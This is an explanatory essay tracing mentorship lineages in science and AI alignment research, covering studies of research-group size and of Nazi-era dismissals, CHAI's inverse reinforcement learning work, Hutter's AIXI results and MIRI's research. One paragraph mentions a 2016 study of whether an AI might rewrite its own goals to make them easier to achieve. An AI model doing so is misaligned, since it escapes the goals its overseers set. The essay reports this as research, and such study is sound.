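A successful scientist often has a large research group, whose members compete for the mentor's time. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) used records of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics to study what happened to people trained in such groups. They defined the size of a pupil's group as the number of people the same mentor had trained within five years of the pupil's graduation. They counted groups in the top quarter for that year as large and those in the bottom quarter as small.

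Xing and colleagues found that pupils from large research groups were less likely to build a group of their own than those from small ones. They counted a pupil as having survived in academic research if he or she trained at least one person in the 25 years after graduation. In the 1990s the survival rate was 30 to 40 percent lower for pupils from large groups. But survivors from large groups had more pupils and more citations per year than those from small groups, and they were over-represented among the most cited scientists.

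This last result measures eminence only among pupils who stayed in science. If large groups lose more of their weaker members, those who remain will look better even if they were taught no more than other pupils. When Xing and colleagues included everyone, pupils from small groups had more citations on average. A survey that starts with eminent scientists and traces their mentors will include those who stayed in science after training in large, famous groups, but omit those who dropped out.

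Xing and colleagues found that people trained in large groups in chemistry and physics were more likely to end up training more than about five pupils, even when the comparison included those who had left research. Elimination therefore doesn't explain all of the advantage in those fields. They found no such advantage in neuroscience.

Xing and colleagues used matching to check whether group size was standing in for something else. They first listed characteristics of each pupil and mentor, such as publications, citations and number of co-authors. They then replaced exact numbers with broad bands, because almost no two scientists have identical records. Next they paired pupils from large groups with pupils from small groups whose bands all agreed, and discarded anyone they could not pair. Finally they estimated the effect of group size within the matched data. Large groups still had lower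 survival, and their survivors still tended to do better. (Group size did not significantly predict who became highly cited in neuroscience.)

The study's list of characteristics includes publications, citations and co-authors from the first five years of the pupil's career. A mentor can influence all of these by suggesting a good project or adding the pupil to a paper, so treating them as independent of the mentor could remove some of the effect the study is meant to measure. But leaving them out would make it harder to account for differences in pupils' ability, because early papers are among the few available signs of it.

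Xing and colleagues think the mentor's attention explains the results. In large groups, pupils who survived had written more papers with the mentor than pupils who dropped out. There was no noticeable difference in small groups, where attention is easier to share. But the head of a large group may give most attention to the pupils who already look most promising, in which case the number of joint papers partly reflects another round of selection.

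Both this study and the one by Liénard and colleagues rely on the Academic Family Tree, a website to which volunteers add mentors and pupils, so the data have gaps. If nobody enters a scientist's pupils, the scientist looks like someone who left research. Ke, Liang and colleagues (2021) linked the site's records to publications in *A dataset of mentorship in science with semantic and demographic estimations*, and they warn that the people on the site may not be representative of academics in general. Well-known mentors probably have more complete entries, which would make their pupils look more successful than the pupils of obscure mentors.

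### The expulsion of professors from Nazi Germany

Randomly assigning students to mentors would be the best way to remove the selection effect. No large study has done this with eminent scientists, but the Nazi government's dismissal of professors allows a partial comparison. In April 1933 the government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors. By the end of 1934 universities had dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3 percent, for reasons unrelated to their students' ability.

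Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while many departments lost none. The dismissed professors, who included John von Neumann and Richard Courant, were as a group much more productive than the colleagues who stayed. Most emigrated soon afterwards, which made it very hard for them to keep supervising students in Germany.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these dismissals to study all 690 people who received a mathematics PhD from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by the citations to papers that the professor had published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, and averaged the scores within each department. Because he used work published before the dismissals, a pupil's later success could not raise the mentor's score by way of new publications. (Later readers could still have noticed a professor's old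 papers because of a famous pupil.)

He then compared how students' results changed in departments where the dismissals had altered the quality of the staff with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. Comparing changes removes the effect of permanent differences between departments, such as Göttingen having better students than most before 1933. It also removes the effect of policies that applied to every university, such as the quotas on new students. The method assumes that results in the two sets of departments would otherwise have changed in the same way.

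Students did considerably better in departments with better professors. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of variation) in the professors' average quality raised a student's chance of publishing the thesis in a leading journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points. Both effects are large, since only 24 percent of all the students published in a leading journal and 19 percent became full professors. The same increase added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per student.

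Waldinger's study is better evidence than matching can provide that the people around a student affect the student's career. It is weaker evidence about individual mentors, because Waldinger measured the average quality of a department's professors, some of whom may never have spoken to the student. Inside Higher Ed reported that the careers of students whose own supervisors had been highly cited suffered most, which suggests that at least part of the effect came through the supervisor.

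The expulsions did not remove selection completely either. Students who had already chosen a department could not have foreseen them, but later students could have known about them when choosing. German students of the time often changed universities, so some able ones may have avoided Göttingen after 1933.

The results also don't show how much of the effect came from teaching and how much from sponsorship. A student whose supervisor had fled to the United States lost both someone to discuss a proof with and an influential supporter when German universities were filling posts. The effect on publishing the thesis looks more like a result of teaching, but the effect on becoming a professor could come from either.

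The outcomes also reveal little about whether an eminent mentor helps produce an exceptional mathematician or only a competent professor. A full professorship in Germany carried some standing, but nearly a fifth of the students obtained one, so it was too common to indicate great eminence. Only 3.2 percent, about 22 people, received more than 100 citations over their lifetimes, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

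Even so, the study offers some support for Collins's second prediction, that personal contact adds something to reading. The expelled professors' papers were already in print, so students who stayed behind could presumably still read them, but they no longer had daily contact with the professors.

Being around good scientists seems to matter most during training. *Peer Effects in Science*, which uses the same dismissals, found that the quality of established professors' departments had no effect on their productivity. Having good co-authors, who could work elsewhere, did affect it. PhD students, who had no such network yet, depended much more on the people in their own department.

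## Doctoral lineages at CHAI and other university groups

PhD students at CHAI often learn from more than one professor. Its Berkeley advisers include Stuart Russell; Pieter Abbeel, whose algorithms let helicopters copy the stunts of exceptional pilots; and Anca Dragan, who designs robots that take account of the people around them. The table lists eight current or former students, with their mentors and present jobs according to CHAI.

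| Pupil | Guided at Berkeley by | Present post |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Dragan, Abbeel, Russell | Assistant professor, MIT |
| Jaime Fisac | Dragan, Tom Griffiths | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Lawrence Chan | Dragan, Russell | METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Sam Toyer | Russell | OpenAI, model safety team |
| Daniel Filan | Russell | Research manager, MATS |
| Olivia Watkins | Abbeel, Trevor Darrell | OpenAI |
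| Rohin Shah | Not named | Google DeepMind, AGI safety team |
| Adam Gleave | Not named | Founder, FAR AI |

Shah and Gleave trained at CHAI, and their research fits with the center's. Shah worked on systems that learn to help a user without knowing at first what the user wants, and Gleave worked on ways to compare reward functions. But CHAI's page does not show which professor advised either of them.

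Only two of the eight hold university posts that normally involve supervising PhD students. The others can pass on what they learned through jobs and fellowships.

There are already a few signs of a further generation. As an intern at CHAI, Steven Wang worked with Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, on extensions to inverse reward design, which treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. Wang was probably learning from him, though CHAI describes only joint work.

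Dorsa Sadigh finished her Berkeley PhD in 2017 and became a professor at Stanford, where she supervised Erdem Biyik. Biyik then went to Berkeley as a postdoc under Russell and Dragan, and is now an assistant professor at the University of Southern California. His ties to Sadigh and to the Berkeley group are both documented, and both involve work on robots that learn from people. CHAI doesn't name Sadigh's adviser, so her link to the older generation is uncertain.

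Genealogies tend to leave out pupils who, unlike Biyik, did not become professors. Wollman's *CSAIL Academic Genealogy* maps the academic ancestry of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and its graph had 1,322 people and 1,473 ties by June 2026. Wollman lost track of graduating students and removed them unless they later became professors. Anyone who took the graph as complete would conclude that the laboratory's pupils nearly always became professors.

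### Inverse reinforcement learning

The best-documented idea in CHAI's lineage began as a question about rewards. Engineers often describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in them, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. In reinforcement learning, a program searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time, usually giving later rewards less weight.

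In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) reversed the problem by assuming that observed behaviour was already optimal and trying to work out what reward would make it so. They hoped this would help machines learn skills by watching, and help scientists discover what an animal or other natural system was optimising.

Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the observed policy. That policy is optimal if, in every state, the action it chooses has a Q at least as high as any other action's. For a fixed policy, Q is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so each condition is a linear inequality. A reward function that satisfies all of them is a possible explanation of the behaviour.

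Too many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy and addresses it by looking for the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. Linear programming, a standard method, can find this reward efficiently. This is a sensible way to choose a reward, but it does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the one the person actually had.

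People often can't say what reward they have in mind, even for things they do well. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, slides for a Brown University course, Parr (2024) asks students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

Ng and Russell wrote the paper together, but Russell was not Ng's doctoral adviser. Ng did his PhD at Berkeley under Michael Jordan, a leading figure in statistical machine learning, and then became a professor at Stanford, where he supervised Abbeel's PhD. Abbeel therefore inherited the idea through Ng's collaboration with Russell rather than through a line of PhD supervision from Russell.

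### Apprenticeship learning

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a program to learn a task from an expert when nobody could write down the reward. Their example was driving, which requires balancing speed, distance from other cars, a preferred lane and much else. Although both could drive, they could not confidently put numbers on these aims.

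They inherited from the earlier work the belief that a reward function describes a task better than a list of actions does. Blindly copying an expert's steering on a highway, for example, fails because the traffic is different each time. They also kept the technique of looking for a reward function on which the expert does better than the alternatives.

Ng and Russell had tried to recover the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng instead aimed only to perform as well as the expert, judged by that unknown reward. This goal let them avoid the problem of degeneracy.

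They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in. If φ(s) lists the features of a state and w lists their weights, the reward is w · φ(s). They defined the feature expectations of a policy π, written μ(π), as the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. The policy's total reward is then w · μ(π). If a learner's feature expectations are within a small distance ε of the expert's, its total reward is also within ε of the expert's. This holds for any weights whose overall size is at most 1, so the learner doesn't need to know the correct ones.

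The algorithm closes this distance in rounds:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights on which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no more than ε.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the process ends after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The designer can then pick a good policy from the collection or have the program choose randomly among several in the right proportions.

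They tested the method in a simple driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated all five. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit as many other cars as possible. The learned policy hit slightly more cars than the driver had, and the learned weights rewarded collisions. In another style, the driver's stated aim was only to stay in the middle lane, ignoring all other cars, yet the learned weights still included a small reward for collisions. The policy imitated the driving well, but its weights were a poor guide to the driver's aims.

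The paper was about making robots easier to program, and its method would work as well for a reckless expert as for a careful one. It became part of alignment research later, when people at Berkeley used it to ask how a machine could learn what someone wants.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Abbeel joined the Berkeley faculty in 2008 and later co-wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) with Russell, Dragan and their student Hadfield-Menell. The paper examines whether a robot could learn human values by watching people and inferring their reward.

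They found two flaws in the simple version of this plan. The first is that a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that coffee is rewarding and seek it for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of getting the person what the person wants. The second is that a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, is a poor teacher. Explaining the steps, showing where the spare coffee is and letting the robot try would teach it better, but inverse reinforcement learning doesn't allow for any of these.

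Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the problem into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ and updates it by watching the human. Because both players gain when the robot learns θ, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, even though nobody has programmed either goal.

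An example in the paper shows why a good teacher should sometimes do worse at the task. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. At the start, the robot treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly more. If they ignored the robot, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expected this would conclude that θ was below 0.5, estimate it at the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. But if the person made one of each, worth 1, the robot would conclude that θ was 0.5 and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 at the start but gains 4.1 later. The person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

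The example contradicts the assumption behind earlier methods that the person being watched behaves optimally in isolation. Ng and Russell made this assumption, and the standard robot in the example is built on it too. But a person who knows that the robot is learning this way can do better by behaving differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore kept inverse reinforcement learning as a special case of their game, in which the robot responds as well as it can to an expert who ignores it, and showed that this is not always the best the two players can do.

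They also tested teaching on a grid where some areas were more rewarding than others. An "expert" demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstration visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 random sets of preferences, robots that saw the teaching demonstrations learned the rewards better and lost less reward when acting alone. But an algorithm produced both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment did not test how people teach.

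The paper draws on earlier work by each of the three advisers. The problem of inferring rewards came from Russell's work with Ng, and the feature expectations came from Abbeel's work. Dragan had studied how a robot can move so that an observer quickly grasps its intention, and the paper describes its own method of choosing informative demonstrations as analogous. These connections suggest why one student with three advisers was well placed to combine the ideas, though they don't show who proposed what.

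### How later researchers developed the game

The 2016 paper calculated the best strategies by assuming that the human and the robot could agree on a plan in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted that this was clearly infeasible in practice. Fisac, guided by Dragan and the cognitive scientist Griffiths, tried to replace the assumption with one closer to how people behave. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the human tends to choose instructive actions, and the robot interprets them as coming from someone who is imperfectly rational but trying to teach. CHAI reports that robots designed this way were more competent collaborators.

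Solving the game also took a lot of computation. The 2016 method treats the players' joint plan as a single decision, which requires specifying what the human would do for each possible θ. With only three actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such plans at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) avoids listing them all by using the fact that the human already knows θ. Its method needs exponentially less computation, still finds the best solution, and doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. Russell, Dragan, Fisac and Hadfield-Menell were co-authors.

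Some of this line of work came from outside Berkeley. Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed a technique that assumes people choose better actions more often but do not always choose the best one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an early version in their experiments. Gleave and Toyer, two CHAI students whose advisers' circle had adopted the technique, later described a version of it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), calling it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

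### Marcus Hutter and the theory of AIXI

Marcus Hutter, a theorist best known for his time at the Australian National University, approached AI through the mathematics of ideal agents. He supervised the PhDs of Shane Legg, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt. Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, where Everitt also works. Leike led alignment work at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in 2024.

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a definition of the most intelligent possible agent. It builds on a prediction method by Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI. Solomonoff's method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. AIXI applies this to a world that responds to the agent's actions. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, updates the weights as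 evidence arrives, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could carry out this calculation, but Hutter hoped it would provide a standard for measuring real systems.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which mathematicians represent by the choice of a universal Turing machine. For pure prediction, the choice makes little difference. An interpreter of fixed length can translate programs from one language to another, so changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions only by a fixed amount. Hutter's theory of AIXI had no similar guarantee for an agent that acts.

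Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the theoretical agent AIXI may never recover from a bad prior. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible environments before it has seen anything. An agent that only predicts can correct a bad prior because it sees the right answer after every prediction. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever taking the action that would reveal its mistake.

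Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". Take any policy π that a computer could follow, however poor, and call AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments ξ. Then invent an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter combined the two into a new prior:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. The new prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, as AIXI requires. Both ν and ξ predict the same observations as long as the agent follows π, so no evidence can change their relative weights, which stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

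Rewards run from 0 to 1. If the agent departs from π, it expects a reward of 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its total expected reward is less than ε. If it continues with π, it expects whatever π would earn under ξ. As long as that is more than ε, the agent will never try anything else. If ε is 0.01, it would stay with a policy expected to earn 2 percent of the maximum, even if a different action would have earned nearly all of it. In a game of predicting random-looking bits, such an agent could get only a third of them right forever, while guessing would get half.

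This removed the theory's main claims to optimality. One was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in this sense. For any two different policies, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second from the moment their actions differ, so the second can't do at least as well in every environment.

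The other claim involved a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter had proposed in 2007. It scores a policy by the reward it would earn across all computable environments, weighted by a prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the measure uses a different prior, and under some priors a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. The result therefore also undermined the best-known work of Legg, an earlier student of Hutter's.

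Leike and Hutter acknowledged that the priors they had constructed were unnatural, so one could object that nobody would choose them. They hoped their results would help to identify natural priors, but they had no satisfactory definition of "natural". Requiring that the chosen language be easy to translate into some reference language leaves open how to choose the reference. Their result shows only that AIXI's definition does not rule out bad behavior, which a sensibly designed AIXI might still avoid.

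Some results still hold. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, though not of actions it never tries. In his 2013 thesis at the Australian National University, Tor Lattimore had also shown how to add enough exploration to make an agent perform well on average in the long run, whatever its prior, but the agent must sometimes take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Leike continued the work in his own thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents a computable version of AIXI from acting at all. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that AIXI can fail with a bad prior and cites a remedy from another paper by Leike and colleagues, in which the agent explores by choosing a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acting for a time as if it were true.

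### Influence from pupil to mentor

Hutter and his student Leike wrote a paper together and described its results in the abstract as "entirely negative". They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of language. This was a real change to a theory that Hutter had been developing for 15 years.

Leike gave precise examples and removed the remaining claims that AIXI is optimal, but he was not rebelling against Hutter, whose definitions and methods of proof he used throughout. In 2014 Hutter had written with Peter Sunehag about the harm that a bad choice of language could do, and Leike and Hutter credit that paper with anticipating their result. Laurent Orseau, who was not a co-author, had already shown that AIXI does not eventually learn to act optimally in every computable environment. It is also unclear whether Leike or Hutter first thought of the dogmatic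 prior.

Leike's later research moved further from his mentor's. With Legg, Everitt, David Krueger and others, he wrote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan for training systems on a reward learned from a user's feedback. The plan doesn't need AIXI, and it draws on the work at Berkeley. The paper credits cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with two insights that also motivate its own plan, and treats communicating a user's intentions efficiently as a key challenge. It also criticises the cooperative game for leaving out important details. If the players can agree on a code in advance, the human can send the robot θ, the parameter that defines the reward, and only ordinary reinforcement learning remains. The hard part is that real people can't write down their preferences in such a code.

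Filan moved from Hutter's lineage to Russell's. In 2016 he worked with Everitt, Hutter and Mayank Daswani on whether an AI might rewrite its own goals to make them easier to achieve. They found that an agent avoids this only if it anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goals. He then went to CHAI at Berkeley as Russell's student, so at least one person there knew the work Hutter's group had done on alignment as well as on intelligence in general.

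### Doctorates that carried general training

A mentor can teach someone to do research without passing on any ideas about alignment. Cameron Allen studied how machines can plan with simplified descriptions of the world during his PhD at Brown University under George Konidaris. As a postdoc with Russell, he is interested in using such descriptions for value alignment.

Paul Christiano's doctoral lineage also appears to run through computer scientists whose own fields were not alignment. Accounts of his training usually name Umesh Vazirani, a Berkeley theorist of quantum computing, as his advisor, and Manuel Blum, who won the Turing Award for work on the theory of computation and its use in cryptography, as Vazirani's. Both ties need checking against the thesis records.

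A longer lineage is usually traced from Michael Jordan through Percy Liang and Jacob Steinhardt to Dan Hendrycks, and it needs the same check. If it is accurate, Jordan and Liang mainly passed on statistics and machine learning, but Steinhardt may also have passed on ideas about alignment. Steinhardt, now an associate professor at Berkeley, studies how to make systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions and how to infer complex human values. Hendrycks, who was a PhD student there from 2018 to 2022 and now directs the Center for AI Safety, works on both problems. He may have become interested in them through Steinhardt or before he arrived.

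Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila, Yoshua Bengio's institute. He studies reward modelling and the risk of human extinction from AI. Bengio has become one of the best-known scientists to warn of that risk. Showing that Bengio was Krueger's mentor and learned from him would require a record of supervision and Bengio's own account of what changed his mind.

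Ideas can also spread without a mentor. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post apparently by Christiano, compares its author's proposal with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. In both, one program learns to distinguish a human's behaviour from a machine's, while another searches for behaviour that the first will mistake for the human's. The post says it is partly meant to show how similar the two schemes are. Its author could make this comparison from the published paper, without having studied under Abbeel or Ng.

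## Lineages outside universities: MIRI and OpenAI's safety teams

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the oldest alignment organisation, and he names no mentor in his accounts of how he learned the subject. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan recalls interviewing him in 2008 on the assumption that he was a disciple of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicts that people will merge with intelligent machines. Horgan came to think that Yudkowsky, who never attended college, was "no one's follower". Yudkowsky told him that nobody could use trends in computer chips to predict when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and that merging with machines was an unlikely route to it.

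### What Yudkowsky learned, and from whom

Yudkowsky described his education in a series of blog posts in 2008. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to the series by Yudkowsky and Ruby, dates the events to roughly 2000 to 2003, though some of the posts go back to his childhood. Yudkowsky is candid about his mistakes, but he admits that he often can't remember the order of events, or even the year.

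In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls his father saying that today's system would have outlawed the car to protect saddle-makers. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's optimistic reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He grew up suspicious of anyone who warned of technology's risks. His father did not guide the research that followed. At nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote in *PS* (1999), a mailing-list post, that his father had not read his web pages and had always thought them youthful folly.

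In 1996, Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. According to *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008), he knew at once that he would spend his life bringing one about. When someone objected that a superintelligent machine might not be moral, he dismissed the objection because he thought greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He held that belief for some years.

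He learned a lot by arguing with people online and elsewhere. In 1997 or 1998 he debated molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building machines atom by atom, with other enthusiasts who said that defending against hostile nanotechnology would be easy. He replied that attackers had had the advantage since the invention of nuclear weapons, and noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. But he concluded only that AI should come sooner, before nanotechnology.

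Another exchange introduced Yudkowsky to Bayesian statistics. A mathematician says that she has two children and that at least one is a boy. What is the chance that both are boys? The usual answer is a third, because three of the four equally likely pairs include a boy and only one of those three has two. Yudkowsky objected that a mother of a boy and a girl might just as easily have mentioned the girl, which halves the weight of the mixed pairs and raises the answer to a half. Someone told him that this was the Bayesian answer, and that orthodox statisticians would not try to guess why she had said what she did.

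*My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) describes what Yudkowsky did next. He emailed a web page's author to ask whether a surprising experiment was real, and the author sent him a scan of a 1973 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists who studied errors of judgement. Yudkowsky knew of a book on the subject, but he had no easy access to a university library and planned to do without anything he couldn't find online. This annoyed Emil Gilliam, who bought him the book.

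Yudkowsky's greatest influence was E. T. Jaynes, a physicist whose *Probability Theory* presents the rules of probability as laws that nobody can break without contradicting themselves. Yudkowsky compared his designs for a safe AI with Jaynes's work and rejected them all. From then on he accepted only designs he understood well enough to see why no other design would work. He also read Judea Pearl, whose book on reasoning under uncertainty showed him how much time he could have wasted on makeshift methods.

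### Whether Yudkowsky was an isolated founder

Randall Collins expects few founders to lack both notable teachers and a circle of able contemporaries. Yudkowsky had no notable teacher. In his account of the years before 2003, the contemporaries he mentions are mostly people he thought were wrong, along with a helpful stranger and a friend who bought him a book. They gave him ideas to argue against and sometimes something to read, which makes them a weak version of the circle Collins describes.

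Yudkowsky later had more contacts. The economist Robin Hanson was a serious opponent, and Collins counts opponents as contacts, so by this time Yudkowsky would not qualify as isolated. MIRI published their exchanges as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky explained the question to Horgan by supposing that an improvement of size δ makes an AI clever enough to find further improvements of size kδ. If k stays above 1, each round of gains is larger than the last. If k stays at some value below 1, the gains shrink and their total approaches δ/(1 − k), so with a k of ½ the total is only twice the first improvement.

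Yudkowsky is a clear exception to the idea that eminent thinkers had eminent teachers, though he was close to isolated only in the years when he formed his approach. His case is consistent with isolated founders being rare, but harder to reconcile with Collins's view that thinkers need to meet face to face. He got from a book much of what Collins says a pupil gets from a master in person, including a model of how to think and the drive to live up to it.

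But the same posts show what he missed by having no teacher. A professor could have told him about Tversky and Kahneman in his first week, and a university library would have had the book. In *The Level Above Mine* (2008), he worries that he spent too much of his youth raising support and working on non-mathematical ideas instead of studying mathematics full-time. Collins says a master steers pupils towards what is worth learning, which Yudkowsky had to find largely by luck.

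### How MIRI found and trained researchers

Yudkowsky wrote that a major reason for his blog was the hope of "some younger mind reading these words and zipping off past me". The posts, known as the Sequences, covered probability, errors of reasoning and the dangers of AI. His novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* reached people who would not have read an essay on statistics. He told Horgan that a diagram can explain a proof of Bayes's rule, but that he had to write a story to make readers feel what it was like to use it.

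Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent alignment researchers say his writings helped them decide to join the field. Although they were his readers rather than his pupils, his writings gave MIRI a supply of people who already shared its view of the problem.

At MIRI's workshops, some of these people spent a few days working on open problems with its staff. In 2015 MIRI added a summer fellows programme, run with help from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques. The first programme lasted about three weeks, less than a third as long as the main MATS programme, so attending it was not enough to make someone a pupil. It was more clearly useful for hiring, because MIRI could watch how a mathematician handled an unsolved problem before offering a job.

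The people MIRI hired had usually learned their technical skills elsewhere. Andrew Critch already had a mathematics doctorate from Berkeley. By the usual accounts, Nate Soares had been a software engineer at Google, Scott Garrabrant had a mathematics doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, Jessica Taylor had studied computer science at Stanford, and Abram Demski had done graduate work on AI at the University of Southern California. These accounts need checking against CVs and thesis records. None of this was training in alignment, so MIRI's influence should show in the problems these researchers chose.

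It does. After reading Jaynes, Yudkowsky set out to extend probability theory and decision theory to minds that reason about themselves and change themselves. Arbital's *Researchers in value alignment theory*, an undated list of people and their work, appears to come from between 2015 and 2017, because it has Soares as MIRI's executive director and Paul Christiano still at Berkeley. Nearly all the MIRI research it names belongs to that project:

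- Benja Fallenstein worked on Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can trust a more intelligent successor whose choices it cannot predict.
- Taylor worked on reflective oracles. These let programs ask about other programs that can ask about them in return, and they answer at random where any definite answer would cause a contradiction.
- Garrabrant worked on logical probabilities, such as the chance that a digit of π too distant to calculate is a 7.
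- Patrick LaVictoire worked on modal agents, programs that decide what to do by proving facts about one another.

Work on modal agents illustrates this research. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. It seems that neither can cooperate, because each first needs a proof about the other.

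Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that the two programs still cooperate. It states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so if P is provable, both cooperate and P is true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both programs cooperate.

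Christiano, LaVictoire, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff helped write the 2014 paper on this result. Herreshoff had known Yudkowsky since at least 2008 and appears in *The Level Above Mine*, so their relationship may have included mentorship.

Garrabrant, Taylor, Critch and Soares, with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, produced MIRI's best-known theorem in 2016. They treated probabilities as prices, so a bet on a mathematical statement with a probability of 0.7 costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. Their algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Demski, who joined later, worked with Garrabrant on a broader account of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

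Yudkowsky posed the problems, but proving the theorems depended on skills that these researchers mostly brought with them. Neither Arbital's list nor a joint paper can establish who guided whom. Critch and Taylor may have learned as much from Garrabrant as from Yudkowsky. MIRI's research programme outlived any one project, but there is only weak evidence that its founder personally trained the people who carried it out.

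### Yudkowsky's search for a successor

Yudkowsky was already thinking about successors in 2008, when he was 29. He thought he might "hit a brick wall at 40" and have nothing left to do but pass his resources to someone younger. When he asked Herreshoff whether he knew anyone more intelligent, Herreshoff named John Conway, the Princeton mathematician. Yudkowsky was disappointed to hear of "some ultra-famous old guy I can't grab".

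*AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI in June 2022, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Near the end, Yudkowsky, then 42, reports that he had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse and had failed, "and yet here I am writing this". He says the essential skill is noticing fatal problems without needing him to point them out, and that "I do not know how to train it into others."

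He did not think money would help much. He argued that paying distinguished scientists $5 million each to switch fields would fail because they had proved themselves on problems with quick, clear feedback, which alignment lacks. In his view, they could not tell good alignment work from bad, and neither could their funders unless he checked everything himself. He had slightly more hope for promising large retrospective rewards for good work. He also conceded that very able people in their twenties who had done the reading had a better chance than most.

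His test of a successor is very hard for a pupil to pass. He says that reading the list cannot make anyone a core researcher, and that his equal would have been able to write it unprompted. Anyone he had taught well would have heard the arguments from him, so they could not show that they would have found them alone. He does leave one way to pass, which is to find and fix the mistakes he was sure his analysis contained.

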